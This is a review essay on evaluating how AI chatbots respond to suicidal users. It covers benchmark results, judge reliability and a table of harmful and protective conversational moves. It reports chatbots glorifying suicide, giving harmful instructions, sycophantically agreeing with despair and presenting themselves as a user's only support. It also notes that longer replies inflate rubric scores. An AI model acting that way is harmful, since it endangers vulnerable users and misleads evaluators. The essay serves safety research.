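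The chatbots made a referral in 99.7% of their first replies, almost always to a named service, and also asked about the user's safety in 72.6%. They differed more in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 continued through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the referral at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot was still making referrals after the tenth refusal.

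Four of the chatbots show how differently they handled a refusal:

| What the chatbot did | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urged outside help (share of replies after a refusal) | 99.9% | 94.5% | 19.2% | 2.6% |
| Asked about safety (same replies) | 2.0% | 97.0% | 83.5% | 100% |
| Asked about barriers to seeking help (same replies) | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
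| Offered to continue talking (same replies) | 0.7% | 94.6% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Made a new referral after the change of subject (share of conversations) | 99.3% | 89.3% | 1.3% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral but rarely asked anything, so its conversations would have revealed almost nothing about whether the danger was growing. Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions every time but stopped referring the user to anyone else. It usually made another referral once the user had changed the subject, which DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never did. GPT-5.6 Luna kept up both the referrals and the questions.

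The coding instructions counted any question about the user's state as asking about safety, including what had happened and how they felt, so Claude Opus 5.5's 100% doesn't mean it asked directly about suicide each time. That figure also comes from only about 150 replies, because the script moved on as soon as the referral disappeared.

The chatbots rarely asked why the user was refusing help. They asked about barriers in 173 (2.0%) of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help. Persistent chatbots wrote most of the 8,818 replies, so the figure mainly describes them, but even GLM 5.3, which asked most often, did so in only 12.2% of its replies after a refusal. Some replies addressed a possible barrier without asking, for example by mentioning that a service was free and confidential. Gatekeeper training teaches people to ask, because somebody who fears the police needs a different answer from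 somebody who has called before and felt dismissed.

Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Gatekeepers are supposed to connect people with help rather than provide it themselves. However, it is hard to code whether a chatbot is presenting itself as the source of support. Four language models judged the same sample and found this behaviour in 14.5% to 35.0% of replies, depending on the model.

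Chatbots sustained 1.26 more refusals after a statement of intent than after passive ideation, a small difference compared with the gap between chatbots. The severity of the disclosure mattered more after the change of subject, when 68.4% of conversations that began with a statement of intent contained a new referral, compared with 40.0% of those that began with passive ideation.

In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one persisted less. Most of the decline came from OpenAI's two model lines, where persistence fell by about half. Persistence in Google's Gemini Flash fell slightly from near the maximum, and both Claude lines had started close to zero.

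It is unclear whether the decline is a step backwards, because Nepal and colleagues say nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. They think it is hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but that repetition alone is not enough. A user who has just received a crisis number can still scroll up to it, and the crisis-line interviews showed no clear benefit from referrals. So a second reply without a number may be fine if the user has expressed a passive wish to be dead, but it is much harder to defend if the user has just said they will die today.

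### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) comes from a team based mostly at the data company Scale AI. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages for its 718 conversations. Of these, 299 have a single user message and nearly all the rest have three. Each conversation has its own rubric of about ten criteria, weighted from 1 to 20. In the longer conversations, the judges read everything but score only the chatbot's final reply.

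The best of the 25 models tested satisfied 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model satisfied 71.4%. Clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, which mainly shows that a reply can meet the criteria. This score is not a fair human benchmark, because the clinicians could see the rubric and in most cases were revising a draft written by a language model.

The models were better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 98.2% of the criteria on not moralising and 94.5% on avoiding harmful content, but 70.3% on practical resources and 46.0% on de-escalation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one resource the clinicians had asked for.

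The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that the chatbot had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, so the last figure is less alarming than it sounds. Usually the guidance was generic or incomplete, or it came in an earlier reply and was missing from the last one. The failures were more serious in the other 5.5%, where the chatbot offered no route at all.

Longer replies also tended to score higher, since they have room to meet more criteria. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, against 320 across all the models, and adjusting for length moved the model from first place to seventh. The adjustment may penalise long replies too heavily, because a safety plan takes space. But a developer who trained a model to maximise the unadjusted score could easily end up with one that sends 700 words to somebody who can barely concentrate.

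When the researchers showed models a reply that met a criterion their own reply had missed, the models usually chose their own as the better one, even though they correctly identified which one met the criterion. They often gave arguments for leaving out the resource. Leaving it out may sometimes have been right, but determining that would require evidence about users, which a rubric can't provide.

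One commercially available model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations that followed a pattern of escalation, but only 0.8% in those about suicide planning. A test that checked only for harmful content would have counted all of these empty responses as passes.

### Longer conversations with simulated patients

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations, varying the instructions and the amount of reasoning. Each configuration talked to the same 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o played the patients, whose problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Some patients were at no risk.

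Scores were much higher than in DistressBench. Overall scores ranged from 81.19 to 98.96 out of 100, and clinical judgement averaged 99.8. The exception was risk exploration, which covers questions about how serious and immediate a risk is and what protects the person. It averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Many models could therefore hold a supportive conversation without finding out how much danger the patient was in.

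Instructions to behave like a therapist raised the score on the two risk measures in 24 matched comparisons and lowered it in 37. They made little difference on average but helped some weak models a great deal, so a company that adds a therapeutic prompt to a model needs to test that exact combination. More reasoning raised the score in only nine of 30 comparisons.

Chatbots showed the same weakness in an older set of simulated conversations. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) introduced a safety test developed at Spring Health, a mental health company. It covers five areas: detecting possible risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of AI. A validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), used 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The AI model used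 as a judge rated half of them potentially harmful because the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. These chatbots are now old, but the omission matters because the research on asking people directly about suicide found no sign that it does harm on average.

### Companion apps at two stages of a crisis

Most of these tests access a model through its API, the connection companies offer to software developers. People usually use the model in an app, which may add hidden instructions, memory and filters. Liao, Lim and colleagues, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI, used the public interfaces instead in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026). They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, at two stages: suicidal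 thoughts without a plan, and explicit planning.

The judge looked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as minimising distress, glorifying suicide, giving harmful instructions and taking the place of professional care.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
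| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, got worse when the user began to plan. Replika's average rose from 6.0 to 18.0 harmful behaviours per conversation, and the "Best Friend" character's rose from 10.6 to 21.2. In 70.8% of the planning conversations, a companion app glorified or normalised suicide, urged the user towards harmful action or gave harmful instructions. Grok 4.3 also got worse, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved.

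Recognising the crisis didn't guarantee a safe reply. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the risk in 85.0% of its conversations and still behaved harmfully many times in most of them. The companion apps were fairly good at listening without judgement but referred users to crisis help far less often than the general chatbots did.

Moderate scoring errors could hardly explain such large differences between products, but the exact numbers are less certain. The researchers chose a bullying character, which presumably raised the companion average. Taking the place of professional care increased more than any other behaviour at the planning stage, but only four of the six experts who reviewed the rubric had agreed with how it defined that behaviour. The simulated user also reacted to each chatbot, so a bad early reply could have led to a darker conversation.

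### What changes as a conversation goes on

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 mental health professionals and trainees played the user. In each conversation they disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, and rated every reply from OLMo-2-32b, an open model. The model nearly always expressed empathy, but it invited the user to keep talking in only 14% of replies. By the seventh disclosure, it was about 16% as likely to do so as at the start. Someone who has just confided seven painful things could feel rejected by a reply without that invitation.

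This was one fairly small model from 2025, and the withdrawal may be much less common in current models. Nepal and colleagues found that most of the chatbots they tested offered to continue in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal. However, the users in that test were insisting on staying, which makes such an offer likely.

Real conversations can be far longer than seven exchanges. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from 18 users' chats in the logs from their earlier study. They gave newer models the real conversation up to a certain message and scored each model's reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when they also received 350 earlier messages. This is some of the best evidence that long conversations weaken safeguards, as OpenAI had acknowledged, because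 the users' words were real and the researchers changed only the amount of history.

The earlier replies in each excerpt came from a different chatbot, often GPT-4o, so a newer model had to continue a conversation that it might have handled differently from the start. The method could also understate the problem. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, its replies were better than the original ones, partly because the researchers had selected harmful conversations, but perhaps also because the original product used memory or hidden instructions that the test lacked.

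In an audit published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for harm that builds up gradually. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes 810 simulated conversations of at most ten turns with nine chatbots. Each of the 30 user profiles paired one of five vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and obsessive-compulsive disorder, with one of six aims for the conversation. According to the project's slides, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, risk accumulated over several turns, often through replies that seemed supportive individually. Reducing one kind of risk could also make another worse. For instance, reassurance comforts most people but can feed the compulsions of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

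### Why the results disagree

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score in K-Bench, but it behaved harmfully at least once in 48.3% of its conversations in the Singapore test. Both results can be right because the researchers measured different things.

| Test | Who plays the user | Length | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | A fixed script | Up to ten refusals, then a new subject | Whether each reply contains a referral |
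| Rein and colleagues | Clinicians' fixed messages | Usually one or three user messages | How many criteria the final reply meets |
| Vowels and colleagues | GPT-4o | Up to 20 turns | Quality across the conversation, leaving out items it never reached |
| Liao and colleagues | A language model | 20 turns | Harmful behaviour in any reply |
| Bentley and colleagues | Three language models | Up to 20 turns | The worst fault in each of five areas |

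A test that fails a conversation if any of its 20 replies contains a lapse is very strict. A chatbot that lapsed in 3% of its replies, independently each time, would fail 46% of its conversations, though an average over the same replies would make it look nearly perfect. The strict count is useful because one bad reply may be enough to harm a user in danger, but it treats a clumsy phrase the same as a harmful instruction.

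K-Bench is lenient in a different way. Some conversations reached the 20-turn limit before the chatbot had got to safety planning or referral, and the researchers didn't penalise it for this. A real user might close the chat at the same point without having received either.

The tests also differ on whether a chatbot should repeat a crisis number. If a chatbot gives the number in its first reply and then asks good questions without repeating it, Nepal and colleagues would record almost no persistence, and it could lose points under DistressBench because the number was missing from the final reply. In the audit of the Ash chatbot, giving the number once was enough. A chatbot that repeated the number ten times would do well on persistence, but the VERA-MH rubric marks repetitive replies as suboptimal. Training a model to do well on one of these tests may therefore make it do worse on another,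 so it matters which rubric is supported by evidence from human counselling.

Nepal and colleagues used the API with no added instructions, so people using the same models in the companies' own apps may get different replies. The Singapore results come from real products, but the companies can change those at any time without notice. The effect of conversation length is also hard to isolate. Scores were 68.5% on DistressBench's longer conversations and 74.2% on its single exchanges, but the longer ones may have been harder or had more demanding rubrics.

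### How far to trust the judges

Raw agreement between a model judge and a human can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. If two raters each pass 90% of replies at random, they will agree on about 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the raters agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%.

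| Test | Judge | Agreement with humans | Human ratings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | Grok 4.3 | 90.9%; kappa 0.68 to 0.88 | One person, 100 replies |
| Rein and colleagues | Majority of three models | Kappa 0.73 | Three clinicians per criterion, 75 conversations |
| Vowels and colleagues | GPT-4o | 94.2%, not corrected for chance | Six clinicians, 151 conversations |
| Bentley and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.81 on a similar chance-corrected scale | Six clinicians, 90 conversations |
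| Moore and colleagues, *DelusionEval* | GPT-5.1 | 77.9%; kappa 0.57 | A human-labelled set from their earlier study |

K-Bench's 94.2% is hard to interpret, though it looks the best. The judge matched the clinicians on all 1,270 ratings of clinical judgement, but models almost never failed on these, so a judge that passed everything might have done nearly as well. K-Bench's judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus on the severity of a patient's suicide risk 77.5% of the time.

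In several of these studies the judge agreed with the clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another. This doesn't mean it judges better than a clinician, because the researchers usually compared the judge with a consensus, which evens out individual differences, but compared the clinicians with each other in pairs. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 among the clinicians alone.

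Some errors also matter more than others. The four judges that Bentley and colleagues tried missed between 15% and 23% of the clinicians' ratings of potential harm. In about one in 20 comparisons between clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm" for the same behaviour. No judge can be reliably correct about those cases until clinicians agree on how to rate them.

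Clinicians found it even harder to say when a conversation became unsafe. Rein and colleagues asked them to label individual turns for safety, but agreement was close to chance (kappa of about 0.03), and the researchers withdrew that part of the analysis. A claim that a chatbot became unsafe at a particular message therefore needs more support than a few raters' impressions.

The Singapore researchers did the weakest check of their judge. Their six experts assessed the definitions in the rubric, not the judge's decisions about actual conversations. The judge was GPT-5.4, made by the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the chatbots that appeared safest, though that doesn't necessarily mean it was biased. Rein and colleagues got almost the same ranking after replacing their whole panel of judges, and Nepal and colleagues found no sign that two of their alternative judges were more lenient towards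 their own companies' models. But nobody has shown either result for the Singapore test.

The simulated users have had less scrutiny than the judges. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study found its simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental health problems, but repetitive and less realistic in how they wrote. When the clinicians rated how openly each user disclosed suicidal thoughts, only 36.5% of their ratings matched what the researchers had intended, so the test may contain too few users who only hint at such thoughts. K-Bench's simulated patients resembled the real users in 50 conversations, but those users had no known risk, so the comparison can't show whether the suicidal patients were realistic.

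None of these tests measured what happened to real people afterwards. In the script about refusals, the user declines in the same words whatever the chatbot writes, so the test can't distinguish a question that would have persuaded someone to call a friend from one that would have made them close the app. Nepal and colleagues want experiments that measure whether people later seek help. Researchers could, for instance, randomly assign consenting users to a chatbot that repeats the referral, one that asks what is stopping them from following it, or one that just keeps talking, and then check a week later who had contacted another person.

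## Which conversational moves are harmful, protective or unsettled

Until researchers run experiments on what users do after different chatbot replies, developers have to rely mostly on evidence from conversations between people. Much of it should transfer. For example, telling a wavering person that their family will get over the death could weaken a reason to live, whether a person or a chatbot says it. But chatbots differ from friends and counsellors in ways that affect which moves are most dangerous.

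### How a model differs from a human speaker

Most of the prosecutions depended on what the speaker intended or knew, and a model has no intent in the legal sense. Requiring intent or recklessness keeps a friend who says something clumsy out of prison, but it does not protect the recipient from harm. Developers should therefore judge a reply by its likely effect on a vulnerable reader. This standard is stricter than the criminal law's and applies to kind replies as well as cruel ones.

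A model also can't see the user or go to them. A gatekeeper can notice that somebody is drunk, sit with them or drive them to hospital. The model usually has only text, and people often leave suicidal thoughts out of what they write. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, researchers used software to estimate from written answers how much support people needed, and the estimates improved significantly when an explicit question about suicide was added. However, *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* explains that some patients disclose only part of what they are thinking, and some who have decided to attempt suicide try to hide it. So a model has more reason than a human listener to ask about suicide, and a "no" gives it weaker evidence that the user is safe.

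Saltz and Leibowicz point out that for some people a chatbot is the only option available at the time, rather than the first choice. In that situation, which may arise late at night, ending the conversation is riskier than it would be if a friend were nearby.

Models also tend to agree with people. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for users' well-being, attributes this to training on human preferences. If raters reward affirmation, models learn to confuse supporting a person with endorsing their beliefs. In the chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, though this measure is broad and includes summarising the user's words back to them, which good counsellors also do. Still, a model is much more likely to harm somebody by agreeing with their despair than by abusing them as Inyoung You abused Alexander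 Urtula.

A model repeats its habits in every conversation, so a fault in it can reach far more people than one careless counsellor could. If about a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a fault that affects one in a hundred of them reaches 10,000 people a week. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that 18.78% of responses passed the basic check but were still markedly sycophantic, and extrapolated this to tens of millions of interactions a day. The true number is probably lower, because some of the audit's prompts were built to invite validation, unlike most everyday requests. One advantage of scale is that a developer who finds a fault can correct it for everyone at once.

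### The moves and the evidence for them

The evidence on harmful moves comes mostly from individual cases, so it can't show how often these moves cause harm. Developers can rule them out without knowing that, because the moves have no known benefit and could lead to a death. Protective moves need better evidence, since each one could displace something more useful in a reply.

| Conversational move | Verdict | Kind of evidence | Strength |
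|---|---|---|---|
| Urging suicide | Harmful | Prosecutions, such as Carter's and Morant's | Strong that it can contribute to a death; none on how often |
| Arguing against hesitation or a reason to live | Harmful | The Carter judgments, allegations in *Raine*, research on ambivalence | Moderate |
| Agreeing that death is the solution | Harmful | Melchert-Dinkel's chats, allegations in lawsuits | Weak on its effect, but no known benefit |
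| Helping with a method or with planning | Harmful | Prosecutions, the reasoning behind means safety | Strong that it can contribute to a death; none on how often |
| Discouraging the user from telling others | Harmful | Allegations in lawsuits; safety plans depend on other people | Indirect |
| Direct question | Protective | Randomised trials and pooled studies | Strong that it does little or no harm on average; weak that it helps by itself |
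| Acknowledging pain | Protective | Monitored calls, interviews with callers | Moderate, all observational |
| Joint problem-solving | Protective | Monitored calls and chats, interviews with callers | Moderate, all observational |
| Exploring reasons for living | Protective | The randomised trial of ASIST training | Moderate; the trial tested a whole package |
| Safety plan | Protective | Pooled studies of patients | Moderate for adults, weak for young people |
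| Means safety | Protective | Studies of safety plans that include it | Weak on its own, with a good rationale |
| Route to a particular person | Protective | Gatekeeper practice, handovers between clinicians | Weak |
| Repeating a referral | Unsettled | Interviews with callers, a scripted test | None on what users do next |
| Ending or continuing the conversation | Unsettled | Crisis-line research, tests of long conversations | Indirect, and it points both ways |
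| Presenting the chatbot as the user's support | Unsettled | Gatekeeper practice, chat logs | Weak |
| Alerting others without consent | Unsettled | Crisis-line practice | Fairly good case during an attempt, poor otherwise |

A model can help someone plan a suicide without giving information about methods. Two of the families suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT offered to help write a suicide note or helped schedule posts to appear after the user's death. These tasks can look like ordinary writing or scheduling, so a filter for dangerous information would miss them.

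Discouraging someone from telling others about suicidal thoughts is one of the easier moves to classify as harmful, although the evidence is indirect. A model can't stay with the person or remove lethal means from their home, so any help outside the conversation depends on someone else knowing.

Asking about suicide more than once seems less risky than people fear. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* tracked patients who answered repeated questions about suicidal thoughts over four weeks. Their suicidal thoughts did not get worse as they completed more questionnaires, and eased very slightly in the first two weeks. A few patients reacted badly. These findings support asking again when something changes, and asking less often if the user finds the questions distressing.

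Connecting a user to a particular person takes more than a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs, where one clinician introduces a patient directly to the next, worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. The research was correlational and took place in a clinic with both services on site, whereas a model has no on-site clinician to introduce the user to. The nearest equivalent is to help the user decide whom to contact and write the message with them.

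Models from different companies differ in how often they recommend means safety. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna recommended it in 97.3% of its replies after a refusal, Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.9% and Grok 4.7 in none. It is hard to justify never raising it with a user who has just said they intend to die tonight, though repeating the advice every time may be excessive.

### Validating pain and validating the wish to die

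A model should acknowledge a user's pain without agreeing that death is the solution, but one sentence can easily express both acknowledgment and agreement. "It makes sense that you feel this way" is kind when the user has said they are exhausted, but it sounds like agreement when they have just written that everyone would be better off without them.

Psychiatrists face a similar problem with delusions and respond with *non-collusive empathy*, which means acknowledging how an experience feels without endorsing the false belief behind it. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. It simulated 4,200 conversations in which users became more distressed and eventually disclosed thoughts of harming themselves or others. Each simulated user had two versions, one with a delusion, such as a belief in a spiritual mission, and one without. All six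 models recognised distress about equally well in both versions, but some directed users with delusions to help less often, by a factor of up to 4.5.

Failures correlated with how much of the user's story the model had accepted by that point, but not with how warmly it had responded to their feelings. The finding about warmth is less certain, because the human raters agreed much less about emotional validation than about safety. Still, some models clearly can respond warmly without accepting the user's story. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for one older open model and 53% to 61% for three smaller ones.

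Hopelessness differs from delusion in that much of what a hopeless person says may be true. A man who writes that he has lost his job, his home and his marriage may be right about all three, and a model that disputes these losses will seem not to have listened. It should accept the facts and question the conclusion that he should die, which usually depends on a further claim, such as that nothing will ever change or that his children would be happier without him. Saltz and Leibowicz give an example of what a clinician might say: "You feel like a burden, can we look at the evidence for that together?" *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which classifies kinds of sycophancy, treats agreeing with someone's unduly low view of themselves as the same kind of failure as flattering them.

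### Respecting a refusal and abandoning the person

People refuse referrals for different reasons, which a chatbot doesn't address by repeating the helpline's number. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, studied people who scored in the severe range for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's online self-test and showed little interest in contacting the helpline. Of the 772 who finished the study, 27% said their problems weren't serious enough. Another 21% didn't think the helpline could help, 19% were scared to talk about their feelings, 12% wanted to solve things themselves and 11% feared that people would find out.

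The researchers randomly assigned people to read either a message tailored to their reason for refusing or the usual general advice. In the tailored group, 33.1% followed the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the general-advice group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored group did rate themselves slightly more likely to make contact later, by 0.22 points on a five-point scale. These results give little support to the hope that a well-chosen answer will overcome a refusal. But both groups were asked for their reason, so the trial didn't test the effect of asking. It also lost more than a third of its participants. About a third of each group still followed the link, which suggests that people who first refuse are often willing to reconsider.

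This evidence suggests that a model should accept a user's refusal of one particular step while staying concerned about the danger. It can stop repeating the crisis-line number, ask what makes calling hard, and suggest something smaller, such as texting a cousin. It should raise outside help again if the user says something that makes the danger seem greater. In the scripted test, no chatbot managed to keep recommending help, ask about safety, be clear about its own limits and ask about barriers.

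Ending the chat after a refusal is closer to abandonment, and Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that cutting somebody off in a crisis may itself be harmful. *Put your personality into the call* reports interviews with Australian men about crisis helplines. The men wanted a real connection before referrals, and some who didn't feel that connection left the call without the support they had wanted. But safeguards weaken in long conversations, so continuing for hours isn't necessarily the caring option. A model might do better to work with the user towards a stopping point, such as when a friend has agreed to come over, but nobody has tested this.

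A chatbot that keeps talking to a user inevitably becomes some sort of support. "We can keep talking while you work out who to call" is accurate and directs the user to another person, but "I'm not going anywhere" promises that the chatbot will always be available, which no company guarantees. It is worse for a chatbot to claim that it understands the user better than anyone else does. Moore and colleagues coded this claim as a form of sycophancy, and it resembles what ChatGPT allegedly told Adam Raine. Companies' models also differ in how often they acknowledge their limitations. After a refusal, Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 90.2% of its replies and Claude Opus 5.5 in 1.3%. Frequent disclaimers may come across as rejection, so neither extreme is obviously right.

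### Talking about death and encouraging it

People may discuss death with a chatbot because they are grieving, writing a novel, reading Camus or caring for a dying parent. Even *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), in which the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld Carter's conviction, left room for general discussion of this kind. The Minnesota Supreme Court did too.

A model that avoids the whole subject fails these people and doesn't reliably protect anyone else. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 RAND study in which Gemini would not say how many Americans die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT declined to name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Yet ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about the lethality of methods. Companies have since replaced those models, but the results show that topic alone is a poor guide to which answers are dangerous.

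Fiction is the hardest case. *From Preference Data to Personalization* counts a model as endorsing something only when it speaks as itself, not when it writes in a character's voice. That is sensible for measuring sycophancy but inadequate for safety, because a fictional character's words still reach a real person, as they did when one urged Sewell Setzer to come home. Some users also present a real request as a story or as research, as one writer cited by Saltz and Leibowicz did during a suicidal period. Software can struggle to tell role-play from sincere statements, and Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to reduce such errors.

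Whether a request is labelled fiction matters less than whether the text could be used outside the story and whether the user seems to be at risk. A novel can convey a character's despair, and the grief of the people left behind, without instructions that a reader could follow. If a user who has been writing about their own hopelessness asks for a scene in which a character of the same age says goodbye, the model should pause the story and ask, as itself, whether they are thinking of suicide, a question that would delay a novelist by only a few seconds.

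A grieving person who says "I just want to be with him" may be expressing only longing, or may be disclosing suicidal thoughts. The model can find out by asking gently.

Where assisted dying is lawful, a model can explain who qualifies, which doctors are involved and what palliative care offers, and talk honestly about the person's fears. Withholding this would treat a dying adult's legal choice as a symptom. But the model shouldn't recommend the choice or give practical help outside the legal process, which includes checks by people who can meet the patient. A terminally ill person may also be depressed or feel like a burden, so the model should still ask directly about suicidal thoughts if they seem to be in crisis.

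### May a model try to persuade someone to live?

Some people object to persuasion altogether. They argue that adults make other grave decisions for themselves, and that disapproving of a decision doesn't give a stranger the right to steer it. They think a company has even less right, because it would be pressing one view of life and death on millions of people who came for something else. Persuasion could also backfire, because users who feel steered may stop telling the truth.

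The best argument for a model favouring life is that most suicidal people are ambivalent. They have reasons to live as well as reasons to die, and the balance can change within hours. Asking what has kept someone going draws on reasons they already have, so it need not impose anyone else's values. Someone who stays alive tonight can also reconsider tomorrow, whereas death is irreversible. A model that stayed neutral between living and dying would not really be deferring to the user's considered judgement, because many users don't have one at that moment.

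Someone who is ambivalent about suicide has reasons to die as well as to live, so a model that explores only the reasons to live is still taking a side. The argument from ambivalence also applies poorly to a terminally ill person who has calmly wanted to die for months. For most other users, I think taking the side of life is justified because death is irreversible and suicidal thoughts change quickly.

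The objection is stronger when applied to methods of persuasion. Van der Burgt and colleagues adopt a definition of persuasive technology that excludes coercion and deception, and a model should avoid both. It can ask about a user's daughter, but it shouldn't say that the user's death would ruin the daughter's life. It shouldn't promise that things will get better, because that may not be true, and it shouldn't threaten to call the police. Crisis Text Line counsellors who got better results used more modest methods. According to Stanford News' *Stanford research could improve counseling on crisis help lines*, they checked that they had understood, wrote personal replies instead of using a template, and brought up the future, after which texters tended to talk about it too.

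### When an attempt seems to be under way

If a user says they have already done something to harm themselves, or are about to, the model should focus on getting them help before exploring their feelings. It should write short messages, ask what is happening now, and tell the user to call emergency services or get somebody nearby to do it. It should also ask them to unlock the door or go to where other people are, and to move away from anything they might use to harm themselves. The uncertainty about repeated referrals mostly doesn't apply here. If the user refuses help, the model should ask again, because they may become unable to seek help later, and each further message gives them a chance to change their mind. The model should keep replying until the user says somebody is with them.

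Whether the company should alert anyone is a much harder question. Crisis lines alert others during a suicide attempt, even without the person's consent. Carter's failure to call for help was criminal because she had helped create the danger. By analogy, a company whose model has encouraged a user to attempt suicide would have a particularly strong moral duty to act, though it would probably discover the encouragement too late.

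In early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that contacted the police about a user's risk of suicide or connected the user directly to a human helper. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it wasn't referring such cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. There are also practical reasons for caution. The company may not know where the user is, and its software can mistake fiction or dark humour for intent. Sending the police to 1% of the roughly one million ChatGPT users flagged each week would mean about 10,000 visits a week, many of them to people in no immediate danger. Some members of minority groups face a higher risk of violence from the police, and users who heard about the visits might stop disclosing suicidal thoughts.

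This suggests that if companies adopt a rule at all, it should be narrow. A trained person would read the conversation first, and the company would act only when an attempt appears to be in progress and the user won't or can't get help. Contacting someone the user chose in advance would be less intrusive than sending the police, but would help only users who had chosen someone.

### One disclosure and four replies

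Suppose a woman is talking to a chatbot late at night. It has already given her the 988 number, and she has said she doesn't want to call. Then she writes, "My sister would be better off without me. Maybe tonight I'll finally do it."

A hard stop might read: "I'm sorry you're going through this. I can't continue this conversation. Please contact 988." Calling 988 could help her, but the reply ends the conversation without finding out whether she means to act tonight, and it offers only the step she has just refused. She already thinks she is a burden and could easily take the reply as confirmation.

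Warm agreement might read: "You've carried so much for so long. It makes sense that you want to rest, and your sister will understand." The first sentence acknowledges pain, which is protective. The second describes death as rest and removes her sister as a reason to stay alive, which are two of the harmful moves in the table. This is the worst of the four replies, although a rater who scored only empathy might prefer it to the hard stop.

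A repeated referral might read, "I hear that you'd rather not call, but please reach out to 988. They're there day and night." This reply isn't harmful, and the user's mention of tonight is a good reason to raise outside help again. But the number is still on her screen, and the reply doesn't ask why she won't call or whether she is in danger now. If she refuses again, the model will have no more information than before.

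The fourth reply to her uses direct questions: "That sounds like an awful weight to carry. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight? Have you done anything to hurt yourself already? If you have, or you're about to, please call emergency services now. If not, I'd like to hear about the 'maybe', and then we can work out who could be with you tonight."

This reply acknowledges her pain without accepting that her sister would be better off without her. It asks about intent, addresses the possibility of an attempt in progress and responds to the one word that shows she is undecided. But it asks a lot at once, and she may not answer truthfully.

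If she says she hasn't done anything but is frightened that she will, the model can start the plan. It asks what put her off calling 988 and what has stopped her from hurting herself on other nights. It asks whether she could wake her sister, and offers to help with a text such as "I'm having a really bad night, can you come and sit with me?" It suggests that her sister look after anything she might use to hurt herself, and asks what she will do if the thoughts get stronger before her sister arrives. If she and her sister aren't speaking, the model asks who else she trusts. If there is nobody, it can suggest 988 again and address whatever put her off.

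## How models are trained for these conversations, and what to aim for

It is easier to choose the best of four replies to one woman than to get a model to reply that well to everyone. Users express suicidal thoughts in many different ways, and nobody at the company reads a message before the model answers it. The developer can only shape how the model tends to respond in advance and build safeguards around it.

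### From a written policy to a reply

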